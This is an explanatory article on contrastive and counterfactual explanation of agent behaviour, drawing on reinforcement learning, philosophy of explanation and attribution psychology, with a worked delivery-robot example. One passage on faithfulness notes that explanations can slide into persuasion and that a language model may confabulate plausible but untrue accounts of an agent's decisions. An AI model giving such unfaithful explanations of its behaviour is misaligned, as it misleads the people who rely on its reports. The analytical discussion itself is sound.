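# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of what AI agents do

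## What it means to ask why an agent acted

A contrastive explanation answers a "why this rather than that?" question by citing what made the difference. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, or what would have happened if something had been different. Computer scientists use both to explain the behaviour of agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe a situation and choose actions in it. Examples include delivery robots, chess programs and language models that book flights.

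People usually ask why an agent acted when it does something they did not expect. Philosophers worked out what people want to know when they ask this, and psychologists studied how people answer. Since about 2017, computer scientists have been building those accounts into programs. Some of these programs explain planners, which work out a course of action in advance. Others explain reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Since 2023, researchers have also turned to agents that run on language models.

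### Agents, policies and action values

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, sets it out. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings, the state, and selects an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. The designer of the task specifies what the agent should achieve, but not how, by deciding what earns a reward.

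A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. A plan is a sequence of actions that a program works out in advance to reach a goal. A plan for an errand might be to charge, collect a parcel and deliver it. A policy for the same errand also covers what to do if the battery is already full.

To compare two actions, an agent needs an estimate of where each one leads. The action value of action a in state s is the total reward the agent expects if it takes a now and follows its policy, π, afterwards:

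Qπ(s, a) = Eπ[ Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a ]

Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and the action at step t, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows. Eπ is the average over everything that might happen next, weighted by probability. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. For a short task, γ can be 1, and the formula then adds up the rewards without discounting them.

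Take an invented robot that has to carry a parcel across a building, with its battery at level 3. It can charge first, which costs 2, and then deliver, which earns 10, for a total of 8. Or it can deliver at once, which earns 10 if the battery lasts and loses 20 if the battery runs dry on the way. At level 3 the chance of running dry is 0.3, so delivering at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The robot charges. With a fuller battery the risk falls and the comparison changes:

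| Battery level | Chance of running dry | Value of delivering at once | Value of charging first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 8 | charge |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 8 | charge |
| 5 | 0.1 | 7 | 8 | charge |
| 6 | 0.02 | 9.4 | 8 | deliver |

The textbook describes a similar machine, a robot that collects empty cans. It chooses between searching and recharging, and receives a reward of −3 each time somebody has to rescue it.

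### Why the code does not hold the answer

The table makes the delivery robot an easy case, because somebody did the sums by hand. Many agents learn their action values instead. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program starts with arbitrary estimates and after each action corrects the one for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in that state, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for delivering immediately from level 3. A successful trip raises the estimate to 1, and a breakdown on the next trip lowers it to −1.1. If the programmer gradually lowers α, the estimate settles near the true value of 1 after many more trips.

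Somebody who reads the code will find the correction rule but not the values 1 and 8, which came from the robot's trips. With four battery levels and two actions, they could still print all eight estimates and compare them. But a robot that steers by camera meets far more states than a table can hold, so its programmers replace the table with a function that has adjustable parameters, nowadays usually a neural network. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, and training sets the weights in them. Each correction shifts weights that are also used for many other states. Someone could inspect every weight and rerun the arithmetic exactly without finding a rule that the robot should charge because its battery is low.

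Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call neural network policies very hard, if not impossible, to interpret. They contrast these with policies from a system by Verma and colleagues, which searches for policies written in a readable programming language. On a simulated race track, the readable policies drove more smoothly than the neural network but had slower laps.

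Readable code helps, but it may not be enough to explain why an agent acted. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) doubts that the algorithm that made a decision is the right tool for explaining it. He proposes that an agent carry a second, more abstract model of its own decision-making, which is used only for explanation and may be approximate. In his view, showing people a complete chain of causes leaves them to work out the explanation themselves.

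### Fact, foil and counterfactual

The event that needs explaining is called the fact, for example that a delivery robot charged its battery. The foil is the alternative that did not happen, which the questioner compares with the fact. For somebody waiting for a parcel, the foil is that the robot delivers it at once.

Miller takes the terms "fact" and "foil" from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Several writers reasonably call the foil "the counterfactual case", since it is contrary to fact, but theorists of causation already use "counterfactual" for something else. On their classic account, C caused E if E would not have happened without C, and the counterfactual is the imagined situation in which C is missing. To avoid confusion, Miller uses "foil" for an alternative outcome and "counterfactual" for an alternative cause. When the robot charges at battery level 3, for example, immediate delivery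 is a foil and a battery level of 6 is a counterfactual.

A good way to check an explanation is to change a proposed cause and see whether the agent would still have acted the same way. With its battery at level 4 or 5 instead of 3, the robot would still have charged, but at level 6 it would have delivered, so the battery level did matter. The penalty of 20 for a breakdown does not explain why the robot charged at level 3. Without the penalty, delivering at once would have been worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7, less than the 8 from charging first, so the robot would have charged anyway. At level 5 the penalty does explain the choice, because without it immediate delivery would be worth 9.

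Computer scientists use the term "counterfactual explanation" in a way that combines the contrastive and the counterfactual. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a way to determine which part of the input one must modify to change the output. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) defines it similarly, in terms of past events that would have brought about the foil. Both definitions describe a search through alternative causes for one that yields an alternative outcome. For example, had the battery been at level 6, the robot would have delivered at once. Other counterfactual explanations take the rejected action as the imagined change and trace its effects. For example, had the robot delivered at once, it would have had a 0.3 chance of running out of charge.

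### What "why did it charge?" can mean

Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The questioner may have expected her to leave it closed or to open the window instead, or may have expected Michael to open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but it doesn't help somebody who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would have been just as good a reason to turn it on.

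A bystander's question at the charging station can be equally ambiguous. If they are asking why the agent charged rather than delivered, the answer is the risk of battery failure. Starting from level 3, the battery fails on three trips in ten, so delivering immediately is worth 1, while charging first is worth 8.

Now suppose they accept that the robot needs power and are asking why it charges now rather than after the delivery. "The battery was low" fails here in the same way as Elizabeth's being hot, because a low battery is a reason to charge at some point and so fits both the fact and the foil. The useful answer is that charging after the trip would cost the same 2 but would not reduce the 0.3 chance of a breakdown on the way.

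Or they may have watched the robot set off without charging the day before, and want to know why it charged today but not yesterday. Telling them that charging avoids breakdowns would not help, because that was also true yesterday. They need to know what changed. If the battery was at level 6 yesterday and level 3 today, that difference is the answer. If it was at level 3 on both days, something else must have changed, perhaps the policy, through an overnight software update. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, treats such questions as a separate type because they compare two actual events, rather than an actual event and a hypothetical foil. He calls the event used for comparison, here yesterday's delivery, a surrogate. A bystander who asks why this robot charged while the one beside it drove off is asking the same type of question.

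Why-questions can also be read without any obvious contrast. The philosopher Daniel Dennett separates "how come?" from "what for?". A reply to "how come?" might trace the robot's charge from the battery sensor through the network to the wheels, while a reply to "what for?" would mention the parcel. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, deny that every why-question has an implied foil. In their view, people ask about plain facts out of curiosity and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens.

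Most bystanders will ask only "why did it charge?" and leave the listener to infer the foil, the alternative they have in mind. People are good at guessing the foil from wording and tone, but a program has fewer cues. The obvious default, "rather than not charging", is a poor one because, as Lipton argued, it amounts to a request for all the causes at once. A specific foil makes explaining easier, since under his Difference Condition the explainer need only cite a causal difference between fact and foil.

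Why-questions are only part of what people want to ask a robot. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. The largest of the 12 categories, with 21.4% of the questions, concerned details of how the robot carried out the task. When participants rated how important it was to them that a robot could answer each kind of question, why-questions had the second-lowest average. Questions about how the robot would deal with hypothetical situations and how it makes sure its actions are correct had the highest. The study probably understates the demand for why-answers, because the videos were demonstration clips and only a few of the written reports described a failure, so participants saw little that would surprise them.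 The hypothetical questions are also closely related to counterfactual ones, since they concern what the robot would do if something were different.

### One action or the whole policy

Explanations also differ in scope. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they aim to explain a single action, a particular sequence of steps, or the entire policy. Puiutta and Veith use the common labels "local" for explanations of a specific decision and "global" for explanations of the model's general behaviour.

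A global description of the delivery robot's policy fits in one sentence: it charges at levels 3, 4 and 5 and delivers at level 6. This lets a listener predict every choice the robot will make, but doesn't explain why it charges at level 5. The local explanation, that the trip was too risky at level 3, gives a reason, but a listener could wrongly conclude that the robot would deliver at level 4. The trade-off is harsher for an agent that steers by camera, because no sentence can describe its whole policy, so a global explanation has to simplify it or cover only part of it.

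### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A justification gives grounds for thinking a decision is good, but as Miller notes, it need not describe how the system reached that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a related distinction for people, between normative and motivating reasons. Normative reasons favour an action in the judgement of a well-informed and impartial observer. Motivating reasons are those that the person acting takes to favour the action and that guide her.

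A reason can justify an action without explaining it, and the reverse is also possible. A second robot might have a timer that sends it to the charger at nine every morning, whatever its battery level. If the battery is at level 3 one morning at nine, charging is the right choice and "8 is better than 1" justifies it, but the robot didn't use those numbers to decide. A counterfactual shows this, since the robot would still have charged with the battery at level 6.

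If the original robot has a faulty sensor that reads 3 when the true level is 6, the reading explains why it charges. But nothing about the real situation justifies the choice, since immediate delivery is worth 9.4. An older entry on reasons for action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar human example, Galahad, who acts on false beliefs and crazy desires. His reasons explain what he does, but no reasons justify it.

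Designers are often tempted to justify an agent's decision. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, many early expert systems merely put their rules into words. Users needed more, so developers began to supply arguments for particular decisions, and researchers argued that this led to better adoption. The review also warns that heavy reliance on justification can turn into persuasion. The person asking wants to understand the decision, but the explainer may want to win trust. Miller notes that a less likely but more convincing story may serve that aim better than the true cause.

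Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour. Language models have made unfaithful explanations very easy to produce. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that a robot's answers have to rest on its real capabilities, decision-making and execution records, and that a language model without such data might confabulate. Given the table of risks but no record of the timer, the model could wrongly attribute the nine o'clock charge to the battery level while getting every number right.

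## Philosophers on "why this rather than that", 1948 to the 1990s

The modern debate about explanation began with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that held at the time. This deductive-nomological model did not include foils. Objections to it led many philosophers to causal accounts of explanation. But every event has a great many causes, and philosophers turned to contrasts to choose among them.

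### Explanation as deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. It drops because the heat reaches the glass tube first, and the tube expands, leaving more room inside. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass did and rises. This explanation combines particular conditions (the tube is made of glass, the water is hot) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand. Anyone who knew all the conditions and laws could deduce that the mercury would drop and then rise.

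Under the model, an explanation must meet four conditions. A description of the event must follow logically from the explaining statements, and those statements must include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. Prediction has the same form, so an explanation is fully adequate only if somebody who had it in time could have predicted the event. By this standard, "a tyre blew out at high speed" does not fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

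The delivery robot's choice seems to fit the model well. The robot takes whichever action has the higher value, and at battery level 3 that is charging first, so it follows that the robot charges. One could object that a robot's policy is hardly a law of nature. The same objection applies to psychology and economics, and philosophers still disagree about whether generalisations in those fields count as laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*.

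The entry also describes several counterexamples. For example, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow. Both deductions meet the four conditions, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Similarly, a bystander who knows the robot's policy and sees it charging can deduce that the battery is below 6, but the charging does not explain why the battery is low.

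Wesley Salmon added a case about irrelevant information. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so it follows that he does not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Michael Scriven gave the opposite kind of counterexample, an explanation that mentions no law: an inkwell tipped over because his knee hit the desk. Hempel replied that anyone who says "because" here tacitly claims that some law connects such knocks with such spills.

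The flagpole and pill examples suggest that an explanation has to cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the other way around, and the pills have no relevant effect in Jones's case.

### Choosing among causes

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. But causal histories are very long, and not every cause in them normally explains the event. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton considers two proposals, that only changes explain, which would rule out the oxygen, and that only causes sufficient for the effect explain. He thinks neither can account for why the same cause explains an event to one person but not to another.

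Lipton discusses a famine in India. A local peasant blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to store food. In Lipton's view, they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why the famine struck India rather than other countries.

Alan Garfinkel had made a similar point in 1981 with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells it: a priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading an honest life. Garfinkel concluded that we explain a state of affairs relative to a definite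 set of alternatives.

Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into an analysis of why-questions. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argues that the word "explains" depends radically on context. His analysis, which Miller summarises, has three parts:

- The topic is the fact that the question is about, for example that the robot is charging.
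- The contrast class is the topic together with its alternatives, for example charging and delivering at once.
- The relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as an answer.

An answer then has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of the class, because A". Anyone who asks the question presupposes that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that some true A bears the relevance relation to the topic and its contrast class. The relation matters because two people can share a topic and a contrast class and still want different answers. If both ask why the robot charged rather than delivered, an engineer may want to hear about the battery sensor, while a customer may want to hear about the safety of the parcel.

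Van Fraassen's relevance relation is an extra ingredient that the context has to supply. Germund Hesslow proposed that the contrast itself can settle what is relevant. He treats the thing to be explained as a difference between an object and a reference class of comparable objects. As Miller reports the definition, a cause C adequately explains why object a has property E, compared with the reference class, if and only if:

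1. for every object x in the class, if C had been true of x, then x would have had E; and
2. if C had not been true of a, then a would not have had E.

Suppose a barn burns down after somebody drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The cigarette meets both conditions, because a cigarette would have burned the other barns too, and this barn would not have burned without it. Oxygen fails the first condition because the other barns contain oxygen and did not burn. But the words "every object" make the definition strict. If the class includes one barn with sprinklers that a cigarette would not have burned down, the cigarette no longer explains the fire. The definition therefore gives sensible results only if someone chooses the reference class sensibly.

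### Three accounts of "P rather than Q"

Lipton compares three accounts of what explains "P rather than Q" and tests them on two main cases. In one, Smith has paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. Both men could have had it, so fact and foil are compatible. In the other, Lewis himself visited Monash University in Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford. Lipton supposes that Lewis could not have gone to both.

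On what Lipton calls the exclusion model, one explains P and then points out that P ruled out Q. Lipton cites a 1988 paper by Dennis Temple, although Miller and Gijsbers both describe Temple's proposal differently, as the claim that "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?". The exclusion model fails for Smith and Jones, since Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. It also fails for some foils that the fact does exclude. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, which suits him and Williams but not Christie. The altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. Johnson's win ruled out both of theirs, so on the exclusion model the altitude would have to explain both contrasts or neither.

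On Lewis's own account, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. The invitation from Monash explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. His wish to be near good friends does not explain it, because he had good friends in Oxford too, and the wish would also have been a cause of a trip there.

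This handles the race correctly but fails if Jones also had syphilis. Smith's syphilis caused Smith's paresis and would not have caused Jones's, so it meets Lewis's requirement, but it does not explain why only Smith fell ill. The requirement also fails if Oxford invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation still would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it no longer explains why he chose Monash over Oxford.

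As a repair, Lipton considers requiring that no cause of the same type would have led to Q, but this rules out too much. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. The Monash invitation would then fail to explain his choice, even if it was the only invitation he had.

Lipton stated his alternative, the Difference Condition, in 1990. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q has to name something that helped to cause P and that had no "corresponding event" in what actually happened where Q failed to occur. He modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for the one relevant difference. Mill's method is used to infer causes from effects, and Lipton links it to inference to the best explanation,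 but the comparison is the same.

The table shows what each account implies about whether Smith's syphilis, or the invitation from Monash, explains the contrast:

| Case | Right answer | Exclusion model | Lewis | Difference Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Smith had syphilis | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Smith and Jones both had syphilis | no | no | yes | no |
| Only Monash invited Lewis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
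| Monash and Oxford both invited him | no | yes | yes | no |

### Charging today, delivering yesterday

The Difference Condition suits the bystander's question of why the robot charged today but delivered directly yesterday. If the battery was at level 6 yesterday and is at level 3 today, the low battery explains the contrast, because it is a cause of today's charging and nothing in yesterday's history corresponds to it. The reward for a delivery and the penalty for charging also affected today's decision, but an explainer can leave them out because they were the same yesterday.

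If the battery was at level 3 on both days and only the policy changed, the Difference Condition rules out the battery and leaves the new policy as the explanation. On Lewis's account, today's low battery would still count as an explanation, because it caused today's charging and could not have caused any yesterday. The exclusion model gives no explanation in either version, since charging today did not prevent the robot from charging yesterday.

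### What Lipton left open

Lipton calls his account "clearly too simple as it stands" and lists questions that a fuller one would have to answer, including how to describe the cause. "The battery was at level 3" looks like the difference between today and yesterday, but the robot would also have charged at level 4 or 5. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, suggests that the answer, like the question, needs a contrast. The robot charged because the battery was at level 3 rather than 6. "At level 3 rather than 4" would be a bad answer, because the robot would have charged at either level.

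Gijsbers uses the same idea on another old counterexample to the deductive-nomological model, in which a lump of salt dissolves in water after somebody has cast a dissolving spell on it. "Because it is hexed" is a bad explanation if the implied contrast is with ordinary salt, which dissolves too. But if a sorcerer's apprentice has mistaken the jar of hexed salt for a jar of silicon dioxide and wonders why the lump is dissolving, "Because it is hexed salt" is a good answer.

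Another question is what makes an absent event a "corresponding" one. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but the lack of that invitation does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton says that it is usually clear in practice which absence matters, but that he would like a principled analysis.

*Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) shows how hard it is to say which absences explain an event. If the milk has gone off, we may say this is because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. We would not say it is because the Queen did not put it back, although the milk would have kept if she had. A rule that only abnormal or unexpected absences explain would exclude the Queen, since nobody expects her to do this chore, but Lavelle and colleagues doubt that any such rule will be enough. Many absences are not anybody's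 failure to do something, and people can ask unusual questions that set normal expectations aside. Lavelle and colleagues look to the contrastive account for a solution, but think it needs a significant adjustment first.

The Difference Condition also works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. Lipton gives the example of a particle that passes through a field and swerves rather than moving in a straight line. The field made the difference, but there is no second particle that missed the field. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to explain machines, because the most natural question about the robot, "Why did it charge rather than deliver at once?", is of this kind. It concerns one robot on one morning, and since the immediate delivery never happened, there is no separate history in which to look for a missing event.

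Lipton suggests that such questions are really about how things would have been different earlier if the effect had not occurred. Even when we compare Smith with Jones, he thinks, we often want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy, and we use Jones as a stand-in for the healthy Smith, whom we cannot observe. But questions about how the past would have been different tend to be very vague. If the robot had delivered at once, perhaps its battery would have been at level 6, or perhaps charging would have cost more than 9 instead of 2, which would have made charging first worth less than 1.

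A foil reduces the vagueness in two ways. It narrows what we are to imagine, since "rather than deliver at once" excludes standing still and driving somewhere else. When the foil is an actual case, it also holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities we do not know about. For example, charging cost 2 on both days, so only the battery is left to explain why the robot charged today but not yesterday.

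Lewis had a stricter view of such reasoning. He held that, on the standard reading of counterfactuals, if today had been different, the past would still have been the same until a small "miracle" broke the actual laws of nature. Lipton finds this incredible, since it implies that the laws of nature would have been different if you had not seen his article. He also argues that it undermines Lewis's account of contrasts. If everything would have been the same until a last-minute miracle put Lewis in Oxford, it is hard to see why his wish for company would have been a cause of that trip but the Monash invitation would not.

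Fact and foil usually differ in several ways, and Lipton leaves that problem open too. Suppose the battery was at level 6 yesterday and is at level 5 today, and an overnight update introduced a penalty of 20 for a breakdown. Yesterday, delivering at once was worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so the robot delivered. Today it is worth 7, so the robot charges. Neither change alone would have made the robot charge. Immediate delivery would be worth 9 at level 5 without the penalty, and 9.4 at level 6 with it. Both are more than the 8 from charging first.

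Each change is a cause of today's charging that was missing yesterday, so the Difference Condition allows an explainer to cite either one alone. A listener who heard only about the battery could wrongly conclude that the robot would have charged yesterday if its battery had been at level 5. Hesslow's first condition is stricter and does better here. Because a battery at level 5 would not have made the robot charge yesterday, the condition accepts only the two changes together as an adequate explanation.

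Differences can also work against each other. If the update had removed the penalty while the battery fell from level 6 to level 3, the value of delivering at once would have risen from 1 to 7. The robot would have charged despite that change, so a program that listed everything new since yesterday would wrongly give the penalty's removal as a reason for charging.

### Does every why-question have a foil?

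Garfinkel and van Fraassen held that a why-question is incomplete without a foil. Van Fraassen's example, which he credits to Bengt Hannson, is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This question is ambiguous in the same way as Miller's question about Elizabeth and the door.

Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, and count plain questions as a type of their own. Miller lists their four types, here with a question about the robot for each:

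| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does a have property P? | Why did the robot charge? |
| P-contrast | Why does a have P rather than Q? | Why did it charge rather than deliver at once? |
| O-contrast | Why does a have P while b has Q? | Why did it charge while the robot beside it drove off? |
| T-contrast | Why does a have P at one time but Q at another? | Why did it charge today but deliver yesterday? |

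Petri Ylikoski distinguished the P-contrast from the two types below it. A P-contrast compares what happened in a process with an imagined, incompatible alternative in the same process. Each of the other types compares two things that actually happened, in different processes. Ylikoski regards the second process as a surrogate for a counterfactual claim about the first, much as Lipton treats Jones as a stand-in for a healthy Smith. Miller later based his formal version of the Difference Condition on this distinction.

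In his 2011 thesis, Gijsbers goes further and denies that Jones is a foil. He thinks the question about Smith and Jones is really two questions, why Smith got paresis rather than staying healthy and why Jones stayed healthy rather than getting it. We answer both by applying the same generalisation about syphilis twice. This fits Lipton's medical case well, and it would explain why the Difference Condition works so much better when there are two actual cases. The distinction does not settle what explains a contrast when there is only one actual case. Gijsbers leaves that to more specific theories of explanation, including one he develops later in the thesis.

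Several philosophers have tried to reduce contrastive questions to ordinary ones. John Carroll and Temple hold that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P and explaining not-Q. David-Hillel Ruben at first added a further item, that P prevented Q. Lipton replies that a contrast can be easier to explain than the plain fact. One evening he went to see the play *Jumpers* while another theatre was showing *Candide*. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out.

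Carroll answered that the preference does explain why he saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers offers the counterexample of a man who repeatedly sticks a knife into his hand and says that putting his hand in a fire would hurt even more. That may explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

Christopher Hitchcock's reduction survives this objection. On his view, to explain why P rather than Q is to explain why P, given that either P or Q was going to happen. The man's answer is then acceptable, because the question lets him take for granted that he would do one or the other. In the same way, the fact that 8 is more than 1 explains why the robot charged, given that it was going to either charge or deliver, but not why it didn't stand still.

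The opposite view also has counterexamples. Paul Humphreys argued that somebody might ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it was green rather than red. One can always add "rather than not burning green", but Ruben dismisses such additions as "a tedious pleonasm". Gijsbers accepts that the plain question makes sense, but points out that it would be a request for everything that made a difference to the green flame, which people rarely if ever want and nobody could supply.

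Gijsbers had defended the contrastive side in 2011, but by 2018 he had concluded that the dispute was merely verbal. He argued that a contrastive explanation is a fragment of the full one, and that every explanation anyone gives is partial. That seems right, and it also limits how far a foil can narrow an explanation. Gijsbers imagines seeing a colleague, Peter, fall past his office window, and asking why Peter is out there rather than safely inside. Peter jumped from the roof, was suicidal, had not seen a psychiatrist, and distrusted doctors because they had once amputated the wrong leg. All of these made a difference between the fact and the foil, so whoever answers still has to decide which to mention.

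## Psychologists on how people explain behaviour, from 1944

While philosophers debated what makes a good explanation, psychologists studied the explanations people give. They found that people usually explain an action by what the agent wanted or believed, and that people do this even for cardboard triangles and self-driving cars.

### Heider and Simmel's film

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed groups of female undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle that has a flap like a door. The two triangles collide repeatedly while the disc moves into the rectangle, and the large triangle then goes in after it. The small triangle opens the door, the disc comes out, and the two of them shut the large triangle inside. The large triangle eventually gets out, follows them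 twice around the rectangle and, after they leave, hits the walls until the walls break.

The experimenters asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. All but one described the actions of living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, the men fight, and she goes into a room to get out of the way. The one exception wrote almost entirely about shapes and openings, but she once called the large triangle "he".

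A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, so their use of human terms is not itself a finding, but their answers were surprisingly similar. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. Half the group saw two men fighting over a woman. Even viewers who thought the other two shapes had provoked the large triangle usually described it as a bully. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

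Many psychologists have taken the film as evidence that people project minds onto anything that moves in the right way. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, offer a different reading. Heider recalled in his autobiography that, when he planned the film, he thought of the small triangle and the disc as lovers or friends, and of the large triangle as a bully who intruded on them. The viewers may therefore have understood a story that he was telling them. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, an attempt to reproduce the findings 75 years later, does not remove this doubt, because its 32 new videos were also designed to depict social plots. Nobody scripts the movements of a robot that has learned its own policy, so viewers could read a purpose into them just as easily and be wrong.

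### Heider's distinctions and Kelley's model

Heider set out his theory of what psychologists now call social attribution in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). Social attribution is the way people assign causes such as beliefs, desires or circumstances to someone's behaviour. One of his distinctions, between causes in the person and causes in the situation, became famous. If a woman rows across a lake, for example, we can credit her strength or the calm water.

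According to Malle and Ickes, Heider cared more about another distinction, between personal causality, where somebody brings something about intentionally, and impersonal causality, where nobody does. Later researchers treated the two distinctions as one, but a cause can be inside a person without being intentional. A man saddened by thoughts of his dead brother, for example, is not sad on purpose. Malle has a stake in this reading, since his own theory begins with intention, but the passages he and Ickes quote from the book support it.

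Harold Kelley turned the split between person and situation into a procedure in 1967. Like Lipton after him, he started from Mill's method of difference. Suppose Maria, who works in the building, kicks the delivery robot. On Kelley's model, an observer who wants to know why needs three pieces of information:

- Consensus is high if other people kick the robot too.
- Distinctiveness is high if Maria does not kick other machines.
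- Consistency is high if she kicks this robot whenever she meets it.

Different combinations point to different causes:

| Consensus | Distinctiveness | Consistency | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | something about the robot |
| low | low | high | something about Maria |
| low | high | low | something about that particular day |

People given such information in experiments often draw roughly these conclusions. Outside the laboratory, observers rarely have it. They see Maria kick the robot once and explain it anyway. They may not want the information either. In 1995, Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues let people ask questions about an event before explaining it, and most asked about possible mechanisms rather than about who else had done the same thing or how often.

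A more serious problem is that the model doesn't explain what Maria was doing. If everybody kicks this robot and Maria kicks no other machine, the cause is something about the robot. But she may have kicked it to free a jammed wheel or to get it out of her way, or she may have tripped over it because it is so low. All three fit the first row of the table. Heider separated "Why did she succeed?" from "Why did she do it?", and Kelley's model suits the first question much better. It would be a sensible way to find out, for example, why deliveries to one office keep failing.

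In 1972, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett used the same split to propose that people tend to attribute their own behaviour to the situation and other people's to character. Knobe and Malle objected in 2002 that this mixes up explanations that cite a person's reasons with those that cite causes such as stable traits. Malle later combined the results of 173 published studies and found that the difference Jones and Nisbett had predicted was close to zero on average.

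### Malle's framework

Malle (2003) points out in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations* that psychologists had used "attribution" to mean both inferring someone's traits and explaining what they did. His own theory deals with explanation and starts with whether people see the behaviour as intentional.

Malle and Joshua Knobe found in 1997 that people call an action intentional when the agent wants some outcome, believes that the action will lead to it, intends to act, has the skill to do so, and is aware of acting at the time. A beginner who hits the bullseye with her first dart wanted to hit it and intended to throw, but most people would hesitate to say she hit it intentionally, because she lacks the skill.

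People explain unintentional behaviour only by its causes, but they can explain intentional behaviour in three ways. They can give the agent's reasons, which are the beliefs and desires it acted on. They can give the causal history of those reasons, which is the background that led the agent to have them, such as its upbringing or training. Or they can cite enabling factors, which explain how the agent managed to do what it intended but not why it wanted to.

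Here are several explanations of why the delivery robot charged:

| Explanation | Type |
|---|---|
| It wanted to avoid running out of power on the way. | reason (desire) |
| It thought the battery was too low for the trip. | reason (belief) |
| Its designers penalised breakdowns. | causal history of reasons |
| The charging station was free. | enabling factor |
| Somebody pushed it onto the charging plate. | cause of unintentional behaviour |

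An explanation's type doesn't determine whether it is correct. At battery level 3 the robot would have charged even without the penalty for breakdowns, so the third explanation is correct only at level 5. Causal histories are often more useful for explaining a pattern than a single action. If somebody asks why all the robots in the building charge so often, "their designers set a large penalty for breakdowns" covers every robot, whatever each one registered on a given morning.

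People can also leave out "wanted" and "thought". "The battery was low" could then be a plain cause, or a belief stated without saying whose it is. The two meanings differ when the sensor is faulty, as in the earlier example where it reads 3 but the battery is at level 6. "The battery was low" is then false as a description of the battery, but "it registered a low battery" is still the right explanation.

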